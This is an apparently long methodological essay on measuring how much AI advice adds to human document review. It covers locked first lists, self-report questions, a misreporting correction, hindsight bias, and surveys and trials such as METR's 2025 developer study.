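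Users who are asked to list every suspicion may pad their lists with guesses. Someone who writes "check the sample size" about every report will sometimes be right by luck. Researchers should therefore count the false entries on the first list as well as the correct ones.

The net gain of 15 is less vulnerable to incomplete lists than the number of new suggestions, because it compares the final reports of two randomly chosen groups that had the same chance to leave things out at the start. It is still too high if the AI only encouraged users to report problems they had already noticed and dismissed. An editor who needs those problems on paper may benefit from that, but it is an error for a researcher studying what people can detect. Asking both groups at the end for everything they noticed but left out would help correct it.

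### People who know that help is coming

Readers who expect computer marks may search less thoroughly before seeing them, as in the eye-tracking study that Kunar cites. Nishikawa described how this can bias sequential studies. Busy radiologists may glance at the scan, look at the computer's marks and only then read carefully, so the marks appear to add more than they do.

Nishikawa also described the opposite bias. Radiologists in a study may read more carefully than they would at work because they don't want colleagues to see that a computer caught what they missed, and this leaves less for the advice to add. In the colon-scan data, readers did slightly better just before seeing the marks than in a separate unaided session, so there was no sign that they had become less careful. But according to AuntMinnie, Nishikawa said that the literature did not show whether either bias was present.

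One remedy, which Nishikawa credited to a study by Gilbert and colleagues, is to withhold the computer's output in a small share of cases. Radiologists know this will sometimes happen, so they can't count on the computer's marks to catch what they miss. Nishikawa thought this could make them too careful, but he preferred slightly understating the computer's benefit to overstating it.

In a study of written advice, the cases without AI output can also serve as the second-look control. Users lock their first list for a document and are then randomly assigned either to see the AI's suggestions or to be asked to look again for the same amount of time. Since nobody knows the assignment beforehand, users should put the same effort into the first list in both conditions. Giving each person only one document, or only one condition, avoids the carry-over problem of crossover designs.

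However, people in this control group thought they might get help, so they may do worse than people who know they are on their own. Suppose a third group in the invented example learns at the start that there will be no AI, gets the same total time and finds 54 problems. The advice then adds 11 findings compared with ordinary unaided work, not 15. The other four make up for people trying less hard because they expected the AI to help. An organisation deciding whether to introduce the tool should use the 11, because its staff will know that the AI is there.

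Researchers can give users a reason to try on their first list by paying them for the real problems on it at the same rate as for later ones. They can also log how long people spend on the first reading and which pages they open. If users who expect advice skip the appendix while users who don't expect advice read it, some of the AI's "new" findings there are problems that users left for the AI to find.

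## Asking users whether they had already noticed the problem

Showing users a suggestion and asking whether they had already noticed the problem it points out is easier than using locked lists, which researchers have to plan in advance and users have to spend time writing. Answers to this self-recognition question depend on memory. Many surveys instead ask whether users would have noticed the problem without the AI, which is a counterfactual, or whether the suggestion was useful, which is an opinion.

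The foundation reviewer's answers show how far these can diverge:

| Suggestion | Had she noticed it? | Would she have noticed it? | Was it useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary overstates the findings | Yes, it was in her notes | Yes | Yes, it made her more confident |
| The appendix percentages do not add up | No | Yes, that afternoon | Yes, it saved her some time |
| The reading test suits older children | No | No | Yes |

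She found all three suggestions useful. Two were new to her, but only one pointed out a problem she would have missed.

A survey could use these wordings:

- Self-recognition: "Before you saw this suggestion, had this point occurred to you?"
- Counterfactual: "Suppose you had not seen this suggestion and had gone on reviewing for 30 minutes with your usual tools. How likely is it that you would have found this problem?"
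- Usefulness: "How useful was this suggestion to you?"

Asking users "Had this point occurred to you?" is safer than asking "Had you noticed this problem?", which implies that the suggestion is correct. The counterfactual question, about whether they would have found the point unaided, specifies a time and a set of tools because otherwise each user will imagine a different baseline.

### When and how to ask

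Asking about each suggestion separately gives much better data than asking once at the end of a session. Someone who sums up 20 suggestions in one answer will probably think of the two or three most memorable. A single answer also can't show whether the suggestions that were new to the user were serious, trivial or false alarms. If there are too many suggestions to ask about, researchers can ask about a random sample.

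The best time to ask users whether they had already noticed a problem is right after they read the AI's suggestion and before they learn whether it is correct. People who learn that a point is right tend to feel they knew it all along, and after a long session they may mistake the AI's points for their own. The question about whether the suggestion was useful should come last, because users who have just praised a suggestion may be reluctant to admit they had already noticed the problem.

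Asking so early can affect what users do next. A user who has just answered "no" may examine the suggestion more closely. If the study also measures uplift, researchers can ask only a random half of the assisted users and check whether the two halves get similar results.

A self-recognition question is about whether something happened, so "yes", "no" and "I don't remember" are suitable answers. Adding "I had noticed something related" helps because a user who had vague doubts about the statistics may otherwise claim to have noticed a specific point about pupils in the same class. For the counterfactual question of whether users would have found a problem unaided, a probability is better. Suppose a user thinks they had a 40% chance of finding each of five problems. If they can only answer yes or no, they will probably say no five times, which suggests they would have found none, whereas their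 probabilities imply they would have found two on average.

Researchers can also ask users who say they had already noticed a problem for evidence from before they saw the suggestion, such as a note, a highlighted passage or a draft comment. They should report claims with and without evidence separately. If a user claims to have noticed 12 of 20 points but has evidence for only seven, those seven claims are fairly secure and the other five are uncertain. Researchers shouldn't count those five points as new to the user, because people don't write down everything they notice.

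### What surveys have asked

BOSC, a conference on open-source software for biology, gave its reviewers automated checks of factual matters such as a program's licence. *AI-assisted pre-review of open-source software submissions* (2026) reproduces the follow-up questionnaire. Reviewers said whether the checks were helpful and, separately, how much time they had saved "compared with the time you would have spent without it". The second question is counterfactual, but it covers only time, not what reviewers would have found unaided. Reviewers also said whether they had double-checked the results, which uses up some of the time saved.

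Users' opinions of a tool can be far more favourable than their answers about its consequences. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that gave authors feedback before they submitted papers to two computer science conferences. The paper reports 124 survey responses from authors at STOC, a theory conference, and 733 from authors at ICML, a machine learning conference.

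| | STOC | ICML |
|---|---|---|
| Found the feedback very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Said it found significant errors in theoretical results that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| Ran new experiments because of it | not reported | 31% |

The questions about consequences are useful because politeness is less likely to distort an answer about an hour's work than one about a general impression. They still don't establish what would have happened without the tool. Jayaram and colleagues argue that the STOC errors would probably have gone unnoticed, since people rarely check the proofs in submissions completely. That is reasonable for the conference's referees, but the papers' authors might have found some of the errors later. One author's comment that the tool found a simple bug that had "evaded us for months" is better evidence, because the authors had a long time to find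 the bug and did not.

The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) added one AI review to the human reviews of every paper that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports about 2,000 survey responses on the AI reviews. The percentages leave out neutral answers.

| Statement about the AI review | Who answered | Agreed | Disagreed |
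|---|---|---|---|
| It was useful | Everyone | 53.9% | 20.2% |
| It found concerns a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching | Reviewers and senior committee members | 46.6% | 21.3% |
| It raised important points that the human reviews omitted | Authors | 34.4% | 37.6% |
| It changed my evaluation or interpretation of the paper | Reviewers and senior committee members | 13.8% | 55.6% |

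The statement behind the 46.6% figure is about an imagined human reviewer, and a respondent could agree with it after spotting the same concern themselves, so the figure doesn't measure how often the AI helped reviewers see something they would have missed. Researchers could check whether the human reviews omitted a point by comparing the texts. The 13.8% figure is about the respondents themselves, but it would leave out a new and correct finding that was too small to change anyone's view of the paper.

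Biswas and colleagues also had people rate AI and human reviews on whether they raised previously unconsidered points. On a scale from −2 to 2, AI reviews scored 0.61 higher than human ones. This is closer to asking users whether they had already noticed a problem, but each rating covers a whole review, so it doesn't show how many points were new.

An older survey is easy to misread in a similar way. *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 308 researchers who had uploaded a paper they had written and received comments from GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken. Of these, 57.4% found the feedback helpful or very helpful, and 65.3% thought it offered, at least to some extent, perspectives that humans had overlooked or underemphasised.

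The 65.3% comes from comparing GPT-4's feedback with human feedback, not with what the author already knew, so it isn't the share of authors who learned of a problem they had missed. One participant wrote that GPT-4 had raised limitations the human reviewers hadn't mentioned, but that "as authors we were aware of it".

Liang and colleagues also asked participants to compare the feedback with their own view of the paper's main issues. More than 70% saw at least partial alignment, and 35% called it considerable or substantial. An author who already knew three of ten points and one who knew six might both choose "partial", so these answers can't be used to count new suggestions. The participants were volunteers and were probably more interested in AI than most researchers.

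Some questionnaire items combine whether users would have had an idea unaided with whether the idea was creative. In *Towards AI as Colleagues*, Quan, Albassam and colleagues (2026) had 20 people brainstorm with two systems, ordinary ChatGPT and a group of AI characters with different professional roles. After each session, participants rated 12 statements from 1 to 7. One was that working with the system led to more creative solutions "that I would not have come up with on my own". Someone who got new but dull ideas would not know how to answer, because only half of the statement would be true.

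The researchers then averaged this item with one about whether the system offered useful perspectives. The group of AI characters scored 5.95 on the combined measure and ChatGPT scored 4.97, a statistically significant difference. When an AI model rated the originality of the conversations from 1 to 5, they scored 3.78 and 3.59 respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few participants. Nobody in the study worked without AI, so neither comparison shows what people would have come up with alone.

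### Asking physicians how the AI influenced them

Self-reports are much more informative when the same study also includes unaided work. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians four to six written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians chose how to manage fluids and blood pressure drugs. Each had AI advice on all cases but one, which the software picked at random. Some groups of physicians received a single recommended treatment, while others received options to consider or options to avoid. A panel of five specialists had already rated every possible treatment.

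After each case, physicians selected which of eight ways the AI had influenced their thinking. Those who saw a single recommendation were more likely than the other groups to report that the AI gave them an initial plan or made them second-guess their own (p = 0.019 for each). This format is more precise than asking whether the advice was useful, because it distinguishes advice that gave physicians an idea from advice that made them reconsider one they already had.

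The physicians' choices help interpret these reports. Physicians who saw a recommendation chose exactly that treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for physicians without AI. By the bound on the probability of necessity, at least 70% of the matches were due to the advice. In the remaining matches, the physician may have chosen the same treatment anyway.

The advice may also have influenced physicians who did not follow it. When the advice was poor, 38.8% chose a treatment one step away from the recommended one, compared with 25.5% of unaided physicians (p = 0.09). These treatments were far more likely to be among the best options than treatments further away. A survey that asked only "Did you follow the advice?" would miss this influence.

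Advice that users say influenced them also doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. Physicians given a recommendation chose one of the panel's top-rated treatments 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for unaided physicians, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Always following the recommendation would have led to a top-rated treatment 31.8% of the time.

The eight kinds of influence came from earlier interviews and observations. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026), 25 physicians thought aloud while deciding on similar cases. The researchers used the label "Confirmation" when the AI agreed with a physician's existing plan and made the physician more confident in it, but not when physicians agreed with the AI and denied that it had influenced them. A survey can make the same distinction by following a "yes" to the self-recognition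 question with "Did the suggestion make you more confident?"

For one patient in the think-aloud study, all the AI displays mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. One physician who saw this said they "wouldn't necessarily have thought about" them unless the patient's breathing got worse. The other physicians' behaviour makes this believable, because 12 of the 19 who saw a mention considered diuretics, compared with one of the six who had no AI. At the unaided rate, about three of the 19 would have considered them anyway, so the mention may account for about nine of the 12. The numbers are small, and a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

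### Suggestions that nobody could have noticed

Researchers can measure how often users wrongly claim to have noticed a problem by mixing in suggestions about problems that users cannot have seen. If users claim to have noticed 20 of 50 such problems, their rate of false claims is 40%.

The simplest option is to invent a flaw. It should be specific, such as a claim that two figures conflict when they agree. A general complaint is less suitable because a user may already have believed it. For example, the reviewer might have thought that the tutoring trial had no comparison group, and then her "yes" would be truthful.

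Another option is to borrow suggestions from a different document. Liang and colleagues used a similar swap to test whether GPT-4's comments were generic. They compared its comments on *Nature*-family papers with human reviews of other papers from the same journals, and the share that matched an individual reviewer's comments fell from 30.85% to 0.43%. For papers from a machine learning conference, the share fell only to 3.91%, so some comments fitted more than one paper. Researchers who borrow suggestions should remove any that apply to the new document.

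Users may recognise an invented or borrowed suggestion as wrong and therefore deny having thought of it. They would then falsely claim to have thought of these suggestions less often than they do with genuine ones. To avoid this, researchers can plant an error in the document after users have read it but before showing them the suggestions. The suggestion about this error is correct when users check it, but they can't have noticed the error during their first reading.

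These checks involve deception, so researchers should tell participants beforehand that some material may be misleading and explain the details afterwards. They should not put invented suggestions into real work, where someone might act on them. They should also use only a few, since users who see many bad suggestions may start to distrust all suggestions.

### Correcting for misreporting

Invented suggestions reveal when users falsely claim to have noticed a problem, but not when they forget that they had noticed one. Researchers can detect both errors by having a subsample of users list the problems they notice before seeing the AI's advice. These users later answer the same question as everyone else about whether they had already noticed each problem, without looking at their lists. Researchers then compare the answers with the lists.

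The correction uses four quantities:

- π is the true share of suggestions whose point users had already noticed.
- r is the share they claim to have noticed.
- s is the share of the points they had noticed that they correctly claim (sensitivity).
- c is the share of the points they had not noticed that they correctly say were new (specificity).

The claims consist of correct ones, which make up πs of all suggestions, and false ones, which make up (1 − π)(1 − c). Therefore

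r = πs + (1 − π)(1 − c) = π(s + c − 1) + 1 − c

and solving for π gives

π = (r + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

This is the same Rogan–Gladen correction that Kim and colleagues used for an AI judge's errors, applied here to people's errors about their own memories.

Suppose a foundation asks its reviewers about 400 suggestions, and they claim to have noticed 60%. The foundation also has locked lists from a subsample, its senior reviewers, covering another 100 suggestions:

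| | Point was on their list | Point was not on their list |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to have noticed it | 45 | 20 |
| Said it was new | 5 | 30 |

The senior reviewers claimed 90% of the points they had listed and 40% of those they had not, so s is 0.9 and c is 0.6. The corrected share is

π = (0.6 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.2 / 0.5 = 40%

Users had therefore noticed 40% of the points, not 60%, and the share of new suggestions was 60%, not 40%.

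The correction applies to the total and doesn't identify which answers were wrong. Users had already noticed 160 of the 400 suggestions, and said so for 144 of them. They also said they had noticed 96 of the 240 that were new to them. "No" answers were therefore correct 90% of the time, but "yes" answers only 60% of the time.

Researchers who have used only invented suggestions know c but not s. They can still calculate a limit by assuming that users never forget, which makes s equal to 1. The formula then gives 0.2 / 0.6, so users had noticed at least a third of the points and at most two thirds were new.

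The price of the correction is a much larger margin of error. If the answers are independent, the standard error of π is approximately

√[SE(r)² + π²SE(s)² + (1 − π)²SE(c)²] / (s + c − 1)

where SE(r), SE(s) and SE(c) are the standard errors of the three measured shares. The 95% interval for the uncorrected 60% is about 5 points on each side. For the corrected 40%, it is about 20 points on each side, so the true share could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the small subsample. Several answers from the same person are not independent, which widens the interval further.

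A random subsample can make the correction unnecessary. If the 100 suggestions with locked lists had been a random sample of all the suggestions, researchers could have estimated the share of points already noticed directly from the lists, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The correction is useful when the people who wrote lists differ from the rest in how much they notice but not in how they misreport it. In the example, the senior reviewers who wrote lists had already noticed half of the points, which would have been too high an estimate for everyone else.

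### When the correction fails

If s + c equals 1, users are as likely to say they had already noticed a point when it was new to them as when they had in fact noticed it. Their answers then give no information about whether they had noticed it, and the formula divides by zero. When the sum is only slightly above 1, a small error in any of the three measured shares can change the result greatly.

The formula can also give impossible results. If the other users had claimed to have noticed only 35% of the points, the formula would put the share they had actually noticed at −10%. This can happen by chance in a small study, but it may also mean that users in the subsample misreport more than everyone else. Researchers should not simply round such a result up to zero.

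Writing a list may change how people answer, because it can strengthen their memory of what they found and because they know researchers could check their claims. If people without lists falsely claim 50% of new points rather than 40%, the true share they had noticed is 25%, and the correction was too small. Researchers can test for this by randomly assigning who writes a list. If people with lists claim a clearly different share of the suggestions than people without lists, writing them has probably changed either their answers or how much they noticed.

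Incomplete lists cause an error in the other direction. Suppose the senior reviewers had noticed ten of the 50 points missing from their lists, and truthfully claimed nine of them. They then falsely claimed only 11 of the 40 points that were new to them, or 27.5%. At that rate, the corrected share of suggestions already noticed rises from 40% to 52%, so slightly fewer than half were new.

Error rates can also vary with the kind of problem. Users may be more inclined to say they had already noticed an obvious arithmetic mistake than an obscure statistical one, because they feel they must have seen the obvious one. If the subsample contained mostly obvious mistakes, its error rates would not apply to documents with mostly obscure ones. With enough data, researchers can make the correction separately for each type of problem.

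Even a perfect correction gives only the share of suggestions that were new to users when they saw them. That share is usually higher than the share users would have missed without the AI.

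## How far users' own counterfactual estimates can be trusted

Researchers without an unaided group often fall back on self-reported counterfactuals, meaning users' own estimates of what would have happened without the AI.

Users can underestimate or overestimate what AI advice added. Once the foundation reviewer knows that the reading test suits older children, this may seem so obvious that she says she would have noticed it herself, which makes the advice look less useful than it was. She may also be so relieved to learn about the faulty percentages that she forgets she was about to open the appendix, and credits the AI with finding a problem she would have found herself that afternoon.

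### Why a problem seems obvious afterwards

Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, after learning something, that one knew it or could have predicted it all along. In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) report more than 800 papers on it, on subjects from labour disputes to medical diagnosis.

In a classic experiment that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, reprinted in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), students read short accounts of events such as a war between British and Gurkha forces in Nepal, and estimated the chance of each of four outcomes. Some students were first told which outcome had supposedly occurred. On average, these students gave that outcome a probability 10.8 percentage points higher than students who had not been told. Fischhoff then told another group the outcome but asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it, and their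 estimates were still 9.2 points higher on average.

That second request is much like asking users whether they would have found a problem without the AI. Each group heard a different outcome, so most of the reported outcomes were false. Users might therefore come to feel they had suspected a flaw even when the AI's suggestion was a false alarm.

Fischhoff (1976) studied judgments about facts instead of events in *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, the report behind a well-known 1977 article. In one experiment, 93 volunteers saw general knowledge questions with two possible answers and gave the probability that a particular answer was right. The table shows the average probability they gave to correct answers.

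| Question | Did they know the correct answer? | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is this answer to be right? | No | 54.9% |
| What did you say earlier? | No | 57.0% |
| What did you say earlier? | Yes | 60.5% |
| What would you have said? | Yes | 64.5% |

When people tried to remember what they had said, those who knew the answer gave figures about 3.5 points higher than those who didn't. Estimates of what they would have said were nearly 10 points too high. This is a good reason to ask users whether they had noticed a problem rather than whether they would have noticed it. However, the volunteers had given their first answers only about an hour earlier, and memory could be much less reliable after a week.

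The bias was largest for surprising answers. Most people think Aladdin was Persian, but in the original story he is Chinese. Volunteers who did not know this gave "Chinese" a probability of 13.4%, while those who had just learned it thought they would have given it 32.1%. Across all the questions, the relationship was approximately

hindsight estimate = 0.24 + 0.73 × actual probability

An answer that uninformed people gave a 20% chance would seem in hindsight to have had a 39% chance, while the estimate for one they gave 90% would hardly change. If AI suggestions work the same way, users will most underrate the suggestions that add the most. Researchers should not use these numbers to correct a survey, though, because people can guess on a quiz with two options, whereas someone checking a report has no list of possible flaws to choose from.

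Warning people about the bias did not reduce it. In a further experiment, volunteers who knew the correct answer thought they would have given it a probability of 62.2%, when the true figure was 52.6%. A group that Fischhoff told about the bias and how to avoid it said 63.1%. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, cite later evidence that people find it hard to imagine not knowing something even when paid to try.

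Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) found that people showed less hindsight bias about a scientific result when they considered how it could have turned out differently. A survey could apply this technique by asking users to write down why a careful reader might have missed the problem before they say whether they would have missed it themselves. But the unsuccessful warning had included similar advice, so researchers should test the technique before relying on it.

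Attempts to repeat the early experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online replication atlas, lists one successful and two failed replications of the 1975 paper. The successful one, with 890 participants, repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome, and found a bias of 0.60 standard deviations. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists one replication of the 1977 work by Slovic and Fischhoff, with 608 participants and a bias of 0.40 standard deviations. Given the hundreds of other studies, the bias almost certainly exists, but its size in a survey about AI is uncertain.

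The wording of the question can greatly affect users' estimates. In *The Illusory-Knowledge Effect*, Begg, Robertson and colleagues (1996) had nearly 1,000 people study facts and then take a general knowledge test. People told to write only the answers they would have known without studying wrote about 20% too many, while those told to write only the answers they had just learned wrote about the right number. A survey could therefore ask half of its users "Which of these points did you learn from the AI?" and the other half "Which had you already thought of?" If the two groups' answers do not add up to the whole list, at least one group is misreporting, but even if they do, users could have picked the wrong points.

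### Forgetting whose idea it was

Users who write up a suggestion in their own words may later remember it as their own. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The AI Memory Gap* with 184 people, who gave five ideas for solving each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans. They came up with the ideas alone for half of the problems and took them from a chatbot for the rest. They then wrote a sentence about each idea, sometimes alone and sometimes with the chatbot.

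About a week later, the participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they remembered, they said whether the idea had been their own and whether they had written the text themselves. They were right about the source of the idea 65.8% of the time and about the source of the text 72.8% of the time. Accuracy for ideas depended heavily on how people had worked:

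| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% |

When people had put an AI idea into their own words, they identified its source less accurately than they would have by guessing, because they usually claimed the idea as their own. Their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 and was hardly higher when they were right than when they were wrong.

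A user who rewrites the AI's suggestions will therefore tend to understate what it contributed, while a user who has the AI polish their own points may overstate it. Suppose a report contains 50 AI points that the user rewrote and 50 user points that the AI polished, and the user's only errors are mistaking one source for the other. At the rates in the table, the user would credit the AI with about 19 of its own points and 18 of the user's. The total of 37 is only 13 below the true 50, but the user would be wrong about the source of nearly half of the 100 points.

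Zindulka and colleagues had participants paste the chatbot's ideas instead of retyping them, so some may have given those ideas little thought. People would also probably remember more accurately if researchers asked them the same day. With a saved copy of the AI's suggestions, users don't have to remember what it said, but the copy doesn't show whether they had already thought of the same ideas.

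People can misremember even how they use AI. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 52 people's chat histories with how those people described their use. The participants under-reported how often they asked AI for judgments and decisions about their personal lives.

### METR's 2025 trial

Other errors make AI look more useful than it was. Grateful users may give it full credit for a good result. Work can also feel easier with an AI, which can make it seem to take less time than it did.

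In a METR trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI. They also recorded how the programmers believed AI had affected their speed.

The 16 programmers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task. The programmers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, averaging about two hours each. When allowed AI, they chose their own tools, mostly the code editor Cursor with two Claude models that are now outdated. At the end, they estimated how much AI had changed their times overall.

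| | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% shorter |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

The programmers believed that a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI had taken them 80 minutes with it, when it had taken about 119. Months of experience had barely changed their opinion.

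The trial was small, and Lijo's more cautious interval for the slowdown just includes zero, so AI may have made no difference to these programmers' speed. But the 20% saving they estimated is far outside even that interval, so the evidence that they overestimated the benefit is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down.

The programmers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it was not. But they misjudged what difference AI made. They recorded the actual times themselves, and these records were good enough to reveal a large error in their beliefs about what would have happened otherwise.

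Screen recordings suggest some reasons for the error. With AI, programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some said the work took less effort with AI. Becker and colleagues note that nobody had to use AI on any task. If the programmers had realised that it was slowing them down, they could have stopped using it, so their optimism may have helped cause the slowdown.

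None of this shows how much time current tools save. A newer model could make the same programmers much faster, and they might still be unable to say by how much.

### Which half of the comparison goes wrong

To estimate the time AI saves, a user has to judge how long the work takes with AI and how long it would take without it. *The efficiency-gain illusion* separates these two judgments. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 600 people to predict how long they would need for small tasks, such as finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you note. A second sample of 1,001 people, some of whom had also made predictions, did the tasks, randomly assigned to work alone or to use the chatbot GPT-4o.

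| | Predicted time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People's predictions of how long they would take alone were nearly right. Almost all the error was in their predictions for working with AI, because they did not allow enough time for writing the prompt and reading the answer. On the easier version of each task, AI made people 10 seconds slower.

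A survey can avoid much of this error by timing the work people do with AI and asking them only how long it would have taken without it. In these experiments, subtracting the actual time with AI from the predicted time without it gives a saving of 12.8 seconds, which is much closer to the actual saving of 7.5 seconds than the predicted saving of 55.7 seconds is.

People overestimated the mental effort of working without AI, but not with it. On a seven-point scale, they expected an effort of 2.66 without AI and reported 2.36, while with AI they expected 1.76 and reported 1.74. Someone who says "I could never have faced that on my own" may therefore remember the AI's help correctly but exaggerate how hard the work would have been without it.

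A little experience with AI made the misjudgment worse. In another experiment, with 592 people, those who had to use AI for their first two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the next ones, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster, although it was faster on these tasks.

Participants made their predictions before the work, whereas survey users make their estimates afterward, when they have seen how long the AI took. The tasks also took less than five minutes, and participants had little at stake. The results are better evidence of why people misjudge time savings than of how large the error is in professional work.

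### Asking about value instead of speed

Early in 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers. It asked how much faster AI made them, but also how much more valuable it made their work, because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have done. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a working week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If AI makes no difference to the other 90% of the week, the overall speed-up is

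0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

Nearly quadrupling one's speed sounds transformative, but the academic has gained only a small website.

Document reviews have the same problem. Suppose an AI lists 60 badly formatted references that would have taken a foundation reviewer three hours to find. The AI added 60 trivial findings, but it is misleading to say that it saved her three hours, because she would never have spent that time on references.

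The median respondent reported working three times as fast. On three questions about value, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. One was how many months equally valuable work would have taken without AI, and another was what fraction of the value respondents would have produced without it. Someone who would have needed two months should also say they would have produced half the value in one month. Answers to the two questions differed noticeably, so the size of the reported benefit depended partly on the wording.

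METR warns that the survey answers are "not necessarily grounded in reality" and cites its own 2025 trial as a reason for doubt. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusual views about AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR suspects that knowing about the trial made them more realistic, but says they may have overcorrected or may do work that AI helps with less.

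METR also looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It had doubts about two more. A fifth seemed to have AI agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity than in value. It had too little information to judge the other two.

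Consistent answers are not necessarily accurate. METR excluded only ten of the original 359 responses for contradictions and other anomalies. The median respondent, looking back to March 2025, estimated the gain in value at 1.3 times. This is close to the 1.25 times implied by the 20% time saving that programmers in the trial believed they had made at about that time. But the agreement only weakly supports the survey figure, because the trial showed that the programmers' belief was wrong.

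METR recommends asking managers or researchers who study productivity instead of the workers. These people may well be better judges of the value of finished work, but a manager has little basis for judging whether an employee would have noticed a particular flaw unaided.

### Tests outside AI

Economists have checked people's counterfactual estimates against randomised experiments. *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?* (McKenzie, 2018) surveyed entrants to a business plan competition whose winners received an average of $50,000. Winners and losers each estimated how their businesses would have done with the opposite result.

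The losers were reasonably accurate about how much the money would have raised their chance of running a business, but greatly overestimated how much it would have helped the business grow. The winners overestimated its effect on both survival and growth. The answers also did not show which kinds of entrant had benefited most.

Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, in *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, used an experimental evaluation of a large US job training programme. They found no relationship between participants' opinions of whether the programme had helped and statistical estimates of how much it had helped people like them. Participants' opinions did correlate with how much service they had received, how well they were doing afterwards, and how much their situation had improved since they joined.

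Each of these has an equivalent in AI advice. Users may rate a tool highly because it gave them a long list, because the final report was good, or because the report was better than the first draft. A user who judges the tool by how much the report improved on the first draft will also credit it with anything they would have found by taking a second look without AI.

Self-reports are sometimes much more accurate. Jakiela and co-authors studied training and cash grants for young people in Africa, and concluded that participants had "remarkably accurate beliefs" about how the programmes affected the kind of work people did. Perhaps this is easier to judge because people can see what others around them do for a living. It may also be easier because the question is about a definite event rather than an amount, which would fit the losers' accuracy about running a business in McKenzie's study.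 If so, "Would you have opened the appendix?" is a better question for the foundation reviewer than "How much worse would your review have been?"

Energy companies have long used similar questions to estimate the effect of their subsidies. If 1,000 households accept a rebate for an efficient boiler and 40% say they would have bought the same one anyway, the company attributes only 600 boilers to the rebate. Evaluators call the other 400 buyers free riders. Some households may claim they would have bought the boiler anyway because they like to think of themselves as responsible, while others may deny it because they want rebates to continue. Without a group that had no access to the rebate, evaluators can't tell which error is larger.

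These surveys often ask about timing as well, since a household might have bought the boiler two years later anyway. Timing also matters for advice, because an author might have found an error unaided but only after publication, too late to be of much use.

### The case for self-reports

Supporters of self-reports can point out that the reports are cheap to collect and cover work no experiment could, and that users may rank suggestions correctly even if they misjudge the size of the benefit.

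The difference in cost between a survey and a trial can be smaller than it seems. METR paid about 70% of its survey participants an average of $200 each, or roughly $49,000 in total. At $150 an hour, the roughly 490 hours of programming in its trial would have cost about $74,000. The survey reached more than 20 times as many people, though, and the trial also needed staff to train the programmers and label recordings. Adding a single question to an existing tool costs almost nothing. But asking more people reduces only random error. If users overstate what they would have found by an average of ten percentage points, 10,000 answers will give a very precise estimate that is ten points too high.

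Surveys can cover more than experiments can, including projects that last for years, past decisions, and people who refuse to work without AI. Such refusals led METR to abandon the design of a follow-up to its trial. However, nobody can check the survey answers in these cases. METR knew of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that had collected both survey and field experiment results from the same people on the same measure. Surveys of hard-to-check work are more credible when they ask for details that someone can verify, such as how many earlier reviews had missed a bug.

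The claim about ranking is well supported when a user accepts a correct suggestion. Y1 is then 1, so the uplift depends only on Y0, whether the user would have found the problem alone. Ranking such suggestions by how many users would have found the problem alone therefore also ranks them by uplift. Fischhoff found that average hindsight estimates kept questions in nearly the right order, with a correlation of 0.92 between the estimates and the probabilities that uninformed people gave. The estimates did shrink the differences between questions, so a true gap of 50 points would appear as about 37.

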